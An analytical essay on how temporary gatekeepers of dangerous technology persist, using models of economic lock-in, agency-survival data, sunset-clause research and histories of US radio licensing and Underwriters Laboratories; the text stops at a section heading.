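# How temporary industry coalitions around dangerous technology become permanent gatekeepers

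## What makes a temporary arrangement last

Governments and industries often put a small group in temporary charge of a technology that looks dangerous or disorderly. In 1927 the US Congress gave a new Federal Radio Commission the power to license broadcasters for one year, and a federal commission still licenses them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use a model that the company was withholding from everyone else.

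Each arrangement created a *gatekeeper*, a body whose consent others need, in law or in practice, to use a technology or get information about it. A statute gave the radio commission this power. Anthropic had it without a statute because it owned the model and nobody else could run it.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Staged access* means releasing a model to a few vetted users first and to wider groups later. Much of the argument for staged access concerns *vulnerabilities*, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. The people who write *patches*, or repairs for these flaws, want to get the best flaw-finding tools before attackers do.

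*Lock-in* occurs when an arrangement continues because it has become hard to leave, whether or not it is still the best one. *Capture* occurs when a gatekeeper's decisions shift towards the interests of the firms it deals with. A *sunset clause* ends a power or programme on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011) explains that sunset measures usually pair the threat of elimination with guidelines for a review.

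### What "permanent" can mean

The phrase "permanent gatekeeper" combines three complaints that need separate answers: that the arrangement outlived its term (duration), that no rival gatekeepers emerged (exclusivity), and that outsiders could not see its decisions and challenge them (accountability).

An organization can easily last a long time without becoming a gatekeeper, or be one only briefly. A testing body might last a century, but if a dozen competitors do the same work, its age hardly matters to anyone who needs a test. A closed group of insiders that answers to nobody might do a good deal of harm in eighteen months.

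Duration is also the weakest of the three complaints. Two radio stations on one frequency in the same town interfere with each other in the second year just as they did in the first. If the danger lasts, a lasting body may be the right response, and calling it "temporary" was a wrong forecast. The concern is with bodies that outlast their reason for existing, and there are several accounts of how that happens.

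### Increasing returns

One explanation for why temporary arrangements last does not assume bad faith. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, models a choice between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in full, and it works with very small numbers.

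Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose permanently between two technologies, A and B, on arrival. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A. When nobody else uses either technology, A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 7. The other half, type S, value B at 10 and A at 7. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for the next user. In a tie, users choose the technology they naturally prefer.

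| Users of A so far | Users of B so far | Value to an R user (A / B) | Value to an S user (A / B) | Next S user picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 / 7 | 7 / 10 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 15 / 10 | 12 / 13 | B |
| 10 | 6 | 20 / 13 | 17 / 16 | A |
| 30 | 6 | 40 / 13 | 37 / 16 | A |

At first everyone picks the option they prefer, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses. Once either option is four ahead, even people who prefer the other do better with the leader. From then on everyone picks the leader, and each pick widens the gap. With these numbers, one option reaches a lead of four after sixteen arrivals on average, and which one does so depends only on the order in which people arrive.

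By the last row of the table, a subsidy of 5 to anyone choosing B would change nothing, because winning back even the users who always preferred B would take more than 21. In Arthur's account, this is why small subsidies to the losing side fail, while a very large one shifts the whole market and drives out the winner.

The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same taste, technology A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 with each user, and technology B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh user gets 20 from A and would get only 8 from B. If the first ten had all chosen B, the eleventh would get 38 from it. Everyone from the third user onwards would have done better if they had all used B, but no one can bring that about by switching alone.

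Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt something for sound reasons, but conditions change after users and their equipment have adjusted to it. His example is the gauge of British railways, which was too narrow for later traffic. This case fits emergency arrangements best. A closed programme may be the sensible choice in its first month. Each new member then brings contacts, shared procedures and staff who know the routine, and a rival programme has to start without them.

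Arthur's analysis fits gatekeepers imperfectly because he assumed that both technologies were open to all and that nobody could price or manipulate them. A gatekeeper usually has an owner or sponsor, who can deliberately create lock-in and can also end it by opening the gate. Arthur also noted that if the gains from size level off, two technologies can share the market, and the early leader then lasts alongside its rival.

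The main dispute is over how much harm this persistence implies. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, a reply to the critics S. J. Liebowitz and S. E. Margolis, the economic historian Paul David argues that path dependence (the outcome's dependence on its own history) is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. An arrangement that persists because it came first is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Someone who calls it one has to identify a better alternative and show that switching would have been worth the cost.

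### The ratchet, and who gains from it

The economic historian Robert Higgs emphasized emergencies in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. According to the Independent Institute's summary, the book argues that national crises wore down the traditional barriers to government growth and left legacies that outlasted each crisis. This claim allows for governments giving back some of the power they gain. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* says that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended, but not all of it. This pattern of growth followed by partial reversal is called the *ratchet effect*. For example, a state might spend 10 before a war, 50 during it and 20 afterwards, which is well below the wartime level but still twice what it spent before.

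The comparison with 10 may mislead, because spending was perhaps already climbing and would have reached 20 by that year without a war. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in a comment at Econlib (2014), where a chart offered in support of the ratchet showed Sweden's spending on its longer-run trend after the wartime spike. After surveying the explanations in *Government Spending*, Gordon Tullock concluded that economists "do not really know why" governments grew.

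The objection is strong against the ratchet as a theory of spending, but weaker against a ratchet in legal powers such as gatekeeping, because a spending chart doesn't show them. The Econlib entry describes wartime powers becoming embedded in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. Its example is New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War and cost the public budget very little.

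Another explanation is that a temporary arrangement lasts when its benefits go to a few firms and its costs are spread across many customers. A licensing rule might be worth $1 million a year to each of ten licensed firms and cost ten million customers $2 each. Customers would lose $20 million and the firms would gain $10 million, but each firm would still pay a lobbyist to defend the rule, and hardly any customer would write a letter over $2. The firms also deal with the agency every week and know its staff. According to a Mercatus Center study of state legislatures, interest groups with access to the executive branch can divert agencies from their original missions. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a large public subsidy that lawmakers adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem, and that grew in scope and size until repeal became exceedingly difficult.

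Concentrated benefits do not guarantee that a gatekeeper survives. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and later trucking, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, were textbook examples of regulators that sheltered incumbents. Yet the board ended in 1985 and the commission in 1995 (Lewis, *The Politics of Agency Termination*, 2002). Regulatory capture may explain a gatekeeper's decisions better than it explains how long the gatekeeper lasts.

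### How often agencies end

In a 1976 study, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman checked how many of the 175 agencies that existed in US executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Only 27 (15%) had gone, which suggests that federal agencies rarely disappear. Lewis reports the result as 27 out of 421, but that total includes agencies that appear only on the 1973 list.

Lewis counted differently, using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of defunct agencies. Lewis recorded the start date and any end date of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Dividing the 251 endings by the total number of years the agencies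 existed gives a rate of just under 4% a year.

Much of the gap between the two counts comes from the way Kaufman sampled. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, appears on neither of his lists. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed the 63 federal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Some 54% of them lasted no more than twelve years, so they opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates. Sixteen, or 25%, still existed in 2007. Kaufman also looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones, and admitted that his selection heavily favoured continuity.

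The other difference is what counts as the end of an agency. Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. He did if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. This often happens. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an authority.

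The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Organisations turn over quickly, but their powers tend to pass to another organisation. This continuity matters more than the turnover to someone who needs a permit, because the requirement may survive the office that administers it. But moving a power can change who influences the decision, which may matter a great deal for accountability.

Lewis also estimated what affects a surviving agency's risk of ending in a given year. A president from the party opposed to the one that created the agency raised that risk by about 67%. Single-party control of Congress and the White House roughly doubled it. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. These findings concern public bodies, which voters can influence through elections. A private consortium has no equivalent of a hostile new president, and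 neither count measures how long consortia last.

Kaufman's answer felt right to so many people because, as Lewis remarks, we are more likely to remember the old agencies that still exist. Lewis names some that we don't remember, such as the Grain Futures Administration, the US Railroad Administration and the US Shipping Board. The same applies to any history of gatekeepers. The radio commission is well known because its one-year term turned into a century, while a committee that controlled something for eighteen months and then dissolved leaves a file in an archive. Famous cases therefore make persistence look more common than it is, perhaps by a lot. They can show how an arrangement came to last, but not how often that happens.

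### Laws that expire

The usual way to keep a temporary power from lasting too long is to write an expiry date into the law. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen makes the fullest case for this in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default, since legislators can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. But passing a law is much harder than blocking one, so it matters a great deal whether supporters must pass an extension or opponents must pass a repeal. Elbridge Gerry made this point in a First Congress debate over import duties, arguing that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block repeal.

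Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that they let lawmakers act on a new risk now and decide again when they know more and the fear has faded. Lawmakers know little about a risk when they first meet it, and a frightened public may want a stronger response than the risk warrants. Telling lawmakers to wait is often useless because they will act anyway, and sometimes they are right to. An end date also means the affected firms must deal with lawmakers again, and a firm that misled them the first time can expect them to punish it. Venture capitalists do something similar when they fund a young company in stages and keep the option to stop.

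An end date also makes a rule worth less to the firms that profit from it. Suppose a rule brings them $10 million a year, and they value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A permanent rule is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $100 million. A three-year rule is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1, or $27.1 million, so they should spend correspondingly less on lobbying for it. *Experimental Rules* (2014) suggests that agencies seldom adopt self-ending rules partly because these are less valuable to interest groups. But the value falls this far only if firms believe the rule will end. If they expect a 90% chance of renewal every third year, it is worth about $79 million.

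Gersen concedes that a second vote is mostly a burden, and an opening for opponents, when the first decision was probably right. Gersen also concedes that legislators may scrutinise a law less carefully because it is temporary, which would undo the benefit of having more information later. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, goes further and argues that, given how Congress works, sunset provisions fail to deliver the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. For tax law, Viswanathan (2007) would limit them to simple incentives of limited duration whose benefits are widely spread. Gatekeeping fits that last condition poorly, because the benefits of being inside usually go to a few.

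Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed on schedule despite proposals to make it permanent. In March 2006, after an intense debate, Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that followed the attacks of September 2001. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research on the American states and finds that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice.

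Two studies of agencies seem at first to conflict on whether a planned end date shortens an agency's life. In Lewis's data, agencies designed to be temporary had about 3.7 times the yearly risk of ending that other agencies had. Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of sunset clauses among the New Deal bodies. The eleven with a clause lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the rest, but the difference did not hold up after controlling for other factors. They suggest that a fixed end date may even protect an organisation for a while, because critics see no point in attacking something about to disappear and staff have a strong incentive to prove themselves indispensable before then.

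Eleven cases is a small sample, and the two studies measured slightly different things. Lewis's category covers agencies with a discrete, time-bound job, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which disposed of the assets of failed savings banks. Boin and colleagues looked for a cut-off date or a fixed budget. Having a job that can be finished may end an agency more reliably than having a cut-off date. The New Deal's eight relief organisations are some evidence for this. They lasted 8.1 years on average, against 31.3 for the others, and Boin and colleagues attribute this to the easing of the poverty and unemployment the organisations existed to treat. They add that sunset clauses had little if anything to do with it.

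## Radio licensing: a one-year commission that became permanent

In February 1927, Congress gave the Federal Radio Commission one year to sort out interference among more than 700 broadcasting stations, after which the Department of Commerce would take over licensing. The department never did, because Congress postponed the date twice and then dropped it. The commission was a government body, but it inherited rules that the department and the radio industry had administered together since 1922 with very little legal basis.

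### A law written for ships

Congress passed its first general radio law in 1912, when radio mostly meant telegraph messages to and from ships. The Act, reprinted in *Radio Laws of the United States* (Udell, 1972), required a federal licence for any transmission that crossed a state line and set detailed rules for distress calls. Two of its clauses later caused trouble. The first had the Secretary of Commerce and Labor issue licences but gave the secretary no general power to refuse them. The second required each station to name a normal wavelength but let it use others outside the range from 600 to 1,600 metres.

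These gaps did little harm until broadcasting arrived. The Department of Commerce issued five licences in its new broadcasting category in November 1921 and another 453 by July 1922. It put these stations on one wavelength, 360 metres, and that summer added a second for powerful stations. (A wavelength in metres is 300,000 divided by the frequency in kilocycles, now called kilohertz, so 360 metres is about 833 kilocycles.)

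### Rules by consent, 1922 to 1925

Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, could not order these stations to separate, so he asked the industry to do it voluntarily. In February 1922 he called broadcasters, manufacturers, amateurs and the armed services to a conference in Washington. In *Radio Gets A Policeman* (republished 2024), Hoover recalled that they accepted voluntary rules and agreed to treat him as umpire between conferences, regardless of their legal rights.

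A second conference followed in March 1923. The Radio Service Bulletin's *Recommendations of the National Radio Committee* (1923) list 19 members, ten of them from government bodies. Hoover appointed the other nine, who included a man from the telephone company AT&T, the president of the amateurs' league and the radio editor of the *Kansas City Star*. The committee recommended allowing broadcasting on wavelengths from 222 to 545 metres. The department offered the longer wavelengths to stations of 500 to 1,000 watts and the shorter ones to weaker stations. Stations could stay on 360 metres but would have to put up with interference. Many of the low-powered stations there belonged to colleges and churches, which saw the scheme as a favour to the big manufacturers.

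A federal appeals court had meanwhile ruled against Hoover in a case involving the company Intercity Radio. The court held that the secretary could pick the least disruptive wavelength for an applicant but could not turn the applicant away, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. The 1923 conference nevertheless declared that the Act let the department withhold licences, and asked every radio manufacturer and broadcaster to abide by that reading. Nearly everyone behaved as if they needed the department's consent, so it was already a gatekeeper in practice. By the third conference, in October 1924, TIME's *Radio Congress* was calling Hoover the "Tsar of radio".

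About 500 people came to the fourth conference in November 1925. In his opening speech, printed in *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (Department of Commerce, 1926), Hoover counted 578 stations on 89 wavelengths, with more than 175 applications waiting. He said there was no room for more stations in crowded areas. He also warned that letting the present users keep their favoured positions, whatever service they gave, would give each of them a monopoly of a channel. The National Association of Broadcasters asked for a test of public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations.

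The conference backed a halt to new licences, and the department stopped issuing them, so newcomers had to buy an existing station. The *Chicago Tribune* could afford to, but the Chicago Federation of Labor could not. Some colleges and churches sold their stations to commercial owners. All this happened before the radio commission existed, under an arrangement everyone regarded as a stopgap until Congress acted.

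Congress was in no hurry to pass a proper radio law. Hoover recalled committee members telling him that the voluntary system was working and asking why he bothered them. The system's success helped delay such a law for years.

### The collapse of 1926

The system depended on nobody challenging it. The department had limited the manufacturer Zenith's Chicago station to two hours a week, so Zenith started broadcasting on a frequency it had not been assigned. Hoover went to court and lost in 1926, because the 1912 Act plainly allowed "other sending wave lengths". The Attorney General then advised that licensed stations could use virtually any frequency, at whatever hours and power they liked.

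Many broadcasters moved to better frequencies. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) found 732 stations on the same 89 wavelengths when it took office, about eight on each. The total had grown by 27% in sixteen months. Some 129 stations were using frequencies between the official ones, where they interfered with the channels on either side as well as their own. Forty-one American stations occupied or overlapped the six channels the United States had left to Canada.

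The disorder was real, but it lasted only from July 1926 to the spring of 1927, and it followed the sudden loss of an authority whose rulings most stations had accepted. It is therefore good evidence that radio needed enforceable rules, but weaker evidence about what kind.

### One year, then back to the department

The *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927, created a commission of five, one from each of five zones of the country. No commissioner could have a financial interest in radio, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The commission could assign frequencies, power and hours, or refuse a licence, when "public convenience, interest, or necessity" called for it. A broadcasting licence could run for up to three years. Every applicant had to waive any claim to a frequency based on prior use.

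The commission was to hold these powers for one year from its first meeting. After that, the Secretary of Commerce would issue licences, and the commission would hear appeals, deal with contested applications and keep the power to revoke. Commissioners' pay reflected this plan, at $10,000 for the first year and $30 a day afterwards, so they would have had to sit for 333 days a year to earn as much. The lawyer W. Jefferson Davis predicted in the *Virginia Law Review* that the commission would "probably function only occasionally" after that first year.

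The deadline applied only to the commission. Congress never promised to end the licence requirement, so even if everything had gone to plan, a broadcaster in 1929 would still have needed federal permission, only from a different official. For its first fifteen months, the commission even had its offices inside the Commerce Department.

### Two extensions and a permanent commission

The commission first met on 15 March 1927. A year later it had barely begun its main task, and Congress kept it going by passing three more laws.

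| Date of law | Licensing power to last until | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1927 | One year from the first meeting | |
| 28 March 1928 | 16 March 1929 | Broadcasting licences limited to three months; equal shares for the five zones |
| 4 March 1929 | 31 December 1929 | Commissioners' terms again cut to end the next February |
| 18 December 1929 | "until otherwise provided for by law" | A permanent chief engineer |

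The first extension, Congress's *An Act Continuing for one year the powers and authority* (1928), became law twelve days after the commission's original year ran out, so under the 1927 Act licensing had already passed to the Commerce Department. The sponsors of the second extension wanted it to run to March 1930, as proposed in the bill in Congress's *Federal Radio Commission* hearings (1929), but the extension in the final law ended eleven weeks earlier.

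The commission became permanent on 18 December 1929, according to the statute in Udell's collection and the "Permanency" section of the Federal Radio Commission's annual report (1930), not in 1930, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications states. Opponents of the commission, who until then could wait for the next deadline, now needed a majority in Congress to repeal it, the shift in the burden of action that Gersen describes.

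In 1932 Congress abolished the Commerce Department's Radio Division and moved its staff and duties to the commission, according to the US Code's *§§83a to 83e. Omitted* (2019). The office best placed to take licensing back was now part of the commission that was supposed to give it up. Two years later Congress's *1934 Communications Act* (1934) replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took on telephones and telegraphs. Under Lewis's rules for counting agencies, this might well count as a death, but for a station owner renewing a licence, little changed except the agency's name.

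Few rivals remained by then. A station in Houston had argued that it needed no federal licence because its signal did not leave Texas. The commission replied that it could not protect licensed stations from interference unless it controlled the unlicensed ones too, and in 1933 a court agreed.

### What the deadlines did to the commission

A commission that might close in a few months finds it hard to hire anyone. Louis Caldwell, who became its first general counsel in June 1928, wrote after leaving that ten men had held its five posts in three years and only one of the original five remained (*Three Years of Federal Radio Commission*, 1930). Congress had twice cut the commissioners' terms to a year, and at the end of each year its committees put them through "gruelling inquisitions" about their conduct and opinions. Senators and congressmen also constantly pressed them for favours in individual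 cases.

Caldwell was defending his old employer, but the commission's own records support much of the complaint. According to the Federal Radio Commission (1928), two commissioners died and a third resigned in the autumn of 1927. For several months afterwards, only one sitting member had Senate confirmation. The commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until August, so it borrowed lawyers and engineers from other departments. It had no appropriation in its first year and relied on the Commerce Department for money. It spent $92,545 in the year to June 1928, less than the $100,000 a year that Hoover had said in 1925 a good station often cost to run.

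The deadlines did give outsiders leverage over the commission, because Congress could regularly question the commissioners and could shut them down by doing nothing. But the deadlines also left the commission with too few staff to resist a lobby or check an engineering claim. Caldwell had been the *Chicago Tribune*'s lawyer at the commission's first hearings in 1927, and in April 1928 he was presenting proposals for several broadcasters. Two months later he was the commission's general counsel. That doesn't prove that he skewed its decisions, but a permanent agency with its own lawyers would have had less need to recruit someone who had represented broadcasters.

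Ending the deadlines made the commission's procedures clearer and gave more people a right to challenge its decisions, but it also made the commission's findings of fact hard to overturn. In June 1930 the commission adopted a written code for its hearings and provided for examiners to conduct most of them. In July Congress let anyone whose interests were harmed by a licensing decision appeal to the courts, but it limited judges to questions of law unless the commission's findings of fact were arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence.

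### What the temporary commission fixed in place

The commission made its most lasting decisions while it was still supposed to be temporary. The 1928 extension included the Davis amendment, which required the commission to divide licences, frequencies, power and hours equally among the five zones. The zones had similar populations, apart from the thinly settled West, but differed greatly in area. The commission pointed out that the same number of stations would serve a compact zone much better than a huge one.

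The commission asked a group of radio engineers for a plan, and in March 1928 they proposed sorting the 90 available channels into three groups. In the version most of them preferred, 50 channels would each carry one powerful national station, 36 would carry an average of two and a half regional stations each, and four would go to small local stations. This plan had room for 140 stations plus the local ones, when about 700 were on the air. The broadcasters' and manufacturers' associations asked for a hearing, where they praised the engineers' ideals but recommended changing as little as possible.

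Before redrawing the map of radio stations, the commission tried to reduce their number. General Order 32 listed 164 stations, more than half in the Midwestern fourth zone, and required each to show that keeping it on the air would serve the public. The hearings lasted two weeks in July 1928. Of the stations listed, 81 received no penalty and 62 lost or gave up their licences. The Museum of Broadcast Communications describes all 62 as licences the commission denied, but the commission actively removed only 26 stations. Another 32 lost their licences by default and four gave theirs up. Some small stations that could not pay for a trip to Washington may have dropped out without anyone judging their programmes, though the figures don't include the reasons.

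The one-year commission issued General Order 40 on 30 August 1928, seventeen months after it began. The Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) lists 40 frequencies, eight per zone, that people came to call *clear channels*. Normally only one station in the country would use each of these channels at night, so listeners hundreds of miles away could pick it up. Each zone also received seven regional and six local channels, which weaker stations shared. The number of clear channels was halfway between the 50 and 30 exclusive channels in the engineers' two sample plans.

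The main winners were the networks, which sent one programme to many stations by telephone line. In one later count, 21 of 24 clear-channel stations that the commission created were network affiliates, though this count cannot cover them all because General Order 40 set aside 40 clear channels. In September 1928 the commission tried to restrain the networks by barring clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other from sharing the same evening programme for more than an hour. The rule never took effect. The commission postponed it five times and repealed it on 20 December 1929, two days after becoming permanent, though the timing may be a coincidence. In the repeal order, it gave the uninterrupted supply of "high-class chain programs" as a reason.

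Educational stations did badly. At the end of 1922, 74 universities and colleges were running stations. The historian Robert McChesney puts the number at 95 in 1927 and less than half that by 1930. The new system suited owners with money. Licences ran for three months at most, rivals could challenge a station for its hours or frequency, and the commission expected modern equipment. A college that could defend its licence once might not manage it several times a year against a commercial station with a lawyer. However, General Order 40 did not single out educational stations, and colleges had been selling stations before the commission existed.

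The system of clear, regional and local channels was still in force more than sixty years later, partly because listeners already owned receivers built for the existing band. The 1925 conference had refused to widen the band partly because this would make millions of receivers at least partly obsolete, and the industry was united in opposing the idea before the commission in 1927. Every new set built for the existing band made the band more expensive to change, which is an example of Arthur's mechanism. Keeping the band also fixed the number of channels, which raised the value of the licences that existing stations held.

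### Did radio need a licensor?

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase argued that a market could determine who broadcasts on each frequency. The usual defence of the commission is that somebody must choose between stations because two on the same frequency ruin each other's signal. Coase agreed that they interfere, but he didn't think this required a commission to choose. Two people cannot use one field as a wheat farm and a car park either, and the usual solution is for someone to own the field. If people could own frequencies, they could buy, sell and lease them, and price would determine who broadcast. Coase wanted government agencies to bid for frequencies too, because they would use fewer if they had to pay.

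Suppose two nearby stations share a frequency, and an undisturbed evening is worth $100 to station A and $60 to station B. If B owns the frequency, A can pay it $80 to stay silent, and both are better off. If A owns it, B won't offer enough to silence A. Station A broadcasts in both cases, and ownership only determines whether it has to pay B. Under licensing, the commission has to guess which station values the frequency more, and the winner gets a valuable licence for free. Coase noted that licensees could then sell their stations at a price that included the value of the licence.

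Coase's example is easier than the real problem in 1927, when about eight stations shared each wavelength, often from different states, and each could hold out for a better offer. Someone would also have had to define each owner's rights by frequency, area, hours and power. Coase's argument shows that a market could replace much of the commission's judgement, but a court or an agency would still have to set the boundaries of those rights and enforce them.

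The economist Thomas Hazlett argues in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that property rights in frequencies were already emerging when Congress stepped in. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station against a newcomer on a nearby frequency because the *Tribune* had been there first and had built up an audience. Congress responded on 8 December with a stopgap resolution, since repealed (US Code, *Radiotelegraphs*), that limited licence terms and, as Hazlett stresses, made broadcasters waive any claim to a frequency. The Radio Act repeated the waiver. Hazlett concludes that Congress cut off a workable solution because licensing gave politicians influence over broadcasters and protected established broadcasters from new competition.

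The commission's early record gives him some support. Commissioner Henry Bellows said in April 1927 that several hundred applicants for new stations could expect only an apology. From March 1927 to June 1928 the commission approved just 32 new stations, while 47 existing ones voluntarily gave up their licences. The commission gave existing stations due consideration and left the band as it was, as the industry had asked.

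Some evidence counts against this account. A single ruling by a state trial court did not establish a national system of property rights, and other courts might have disagreed. Existing stations also suffered under the commission, so the gains went mainly to the large ones. The Radio Act barred licences for firms that a court had found guilty of monopolising radio, and the manufacturer RCA apparently loosened its hold over competitors in 1931 because it feared losing its network's licences. A property system based on who came first would also have favoured incumbents, by giving them their channels permanently, which is the outcome Hoover had warned about in 1925.

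Coase's idea would have given newcomers with enough money a way into radio that did not depend on an official's opinion. Colleges and churches might have fared no better, since they had already lost out in the market for stations after 1925. Congress adopted part of the idea in 1993, when it allowed the FCC to auction certain licences, but the FCC still decides what is for sale and on what terms.

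### Access that expires, or needs no licence

Radio law has long offered smaller permissions alongside its main licences that are easier to get and to end. The 1912 Act let the secretary grant special temporary licences to stations doing experiments, at any power and on any wavelength, if they kept interference to a minimum. In 1930 the radio commission used experimental licences to open up frequencies above 23,000 kilocycles, where experimenters had no audiences or established rivals to consider and nobody yet knew how signals behaved.

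In 1964 Congress gave the FCC wider authority to grant 60-day special temporary permission for certain uses other than broadcasting. Such permission suits a job with a natural end much better than a business that needs customers and equipment, as the broadcasting licences of 1927 show. The Federal Radio Commission issued them for 60 days and then extended them repeatedly, including ten times in the 1928 round of extensions. Stations treated them as continuing rights, and letting them all lapse would have caused an uproar.

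The FCC went further in 1985, when it opened three frequency bands to low-power devices that spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies to cope better with interference. Users need no individual licence, but they must accept interference from others and not disrupt licensed services. Engineers later designed Wi-Fi to use these bands. The approach relies on cheap electronics that can separate a signal from others nearby, which the receivers of 1927 could not do, and it suits short distances better than broadcasting across half a continent. The FCC still limits power and requires approval for equipment, but manufacturers are responsible for meeting these requirements.

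## Electrical safety: the insurers' laboratory and the end of its privileged position

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) became the main gatekeeper of American electrical safety without any statute. Fire insurers hired an engineer to inspect one exhibition, then helped pay for his laboratory, and over the next few decades its label became nearly indispensable to manufacturers. Federal workplace rules named UL in the 1970s, and a rival laboratory spent fourteen years getting the government to remove the name.

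### From one exhibition to a laboratory

The World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago on 1 May 1893, when President Cleveland lit 100,000 bulbs with one switch, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Miles of new wiring ran through buildings of plaster and jute. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), its authorised history, says fire insurers had considered refusing cover in 1892. Instead, the Chicago insurers' associations brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. The insurers then covered the fair, at least partly because of his inspections. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair had no major electrical fire, though there were smaller ones.

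Merrill's inspection job ended with the fair. The Boston insurers had already rejected his proposal to have equipment tested before it went on sale. But manufacturers he met in Chicago wanted a way to confirm that their products were safe, and in 1894 he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau with backing from insurers and some of these manufacturers. He started with $350 of equipment, according to Brady's *129 Years*. In its first report, dated 24 March 1894, the bureau found that a brand of asbestos paper was fireproof but did not work as an insulator. In 1895 it completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

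The insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, soon began contributing money to the bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in the early 1900s and began its label service in 1906. In 1914, UL agreed on a division of work with the National Board and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes fire and electrical codes. UL alone would judge whether a device was suitable.

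UL separated its finances from the National Board's in 1917 and relied on fees from manufacturers, who paid whether their products passed or failed. Roughly half passed. UL issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

### How a label became a requirement

Insurers pay for fire damage, so they have a reason to find out what causes fires. Logue argues that competition turns insurers into private regulators, because those that reduce their customers' risks can charge less and attract more business. No insurer could afford to test every switch and socket on the market, but a shared laboratory could, and inspectors could then check a product quickly by looking for the laboratory's label.

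Suppose a warehouse owner pays $600 a year for fire insurance with unlabelled fittings and $500 with labelled ones. If the labelled fittings cost $200 more, the lower premium makes up the difference in two years. If the insurer refuses to cover unlabelled fittings, the owner has to buy labelled ones, find another insurer or go uninsured.

Local officials also gave the laboratories' labels legal force. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) said in a rule that officials who adopted the NFPA's codes had always relied on independent laboratories to test equipment (Federal Register, 1988). An unlabelled product could therefore fail a building inspection as well as cost more to insure, and shops had little reason to stock goods that their customers might not be allowed to install. The electrical manufacturers' association told OSHA that some firms had a sales policy of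 not making any product without an outside laboratory's listing.

This resembles Arthur's increasing returns. Each insurer or city that accepted the label made it more valuable to manufacturers, and each labelled product made it easier for the next city to require the label. A rival offering the same test at half the price would still have had to persuade hundreds of insurers and inspectors to accept its mark. Lower fees were also a weak attraction. OSHA found that testing was such a small part of a product's cost that even a large fee increase would probably not deter manufacturers.

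UL depended on fees from the firms it judged, which created a risk of capture. It reduced that risk by charging whether or not a product passed and by having councils of outside experts review its findings. Many of these experts worked for insurers, which would have paid for the fires if the label had become too easy to get.

### The case for private testing

Private testing was quick compared with government. In 1916 a UL test took a month on average, and the slowest took six months. OSHA published a procedure for accrediting laboratories in 1973 and had still not used it in 1988. A laboratory can also adapt an existing test to a new product without waiting for an agency to write a rule.

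UL also built expertise that the government did not have. It began testing the fire resistance of building columns in 1910, and ten years later its curve for the temperature of a test fire over time became a national standard. By the 1980s UL had developed most of the test standards for the workplace equipment that OSHA's rules covered. OSHA considered choosing the standards itself but decided this would be burdensome and unnecessary.

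When OSHA ended UL's special status in 1988, it concluded that the existing system had produced safe products. This is useful evidence, but OSHA had relied on UL since the early 1970s, and it did not compare UL's record with that of a more open system. Much of the evidence for UL's early achievements comes from UL. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) carries UL's copyright.

Asbestos is the clearest mark against that record. UL's authorised history acknowledges that the laboratory's work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material resisted fire and probably saved many lives, but it killed people who inhaled its fibres. Fire insurers had no financial reason to look for lung disease, and a laboratory testing for fire hazards could easily miss it.

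### A safety committee and a competitor's boiler device

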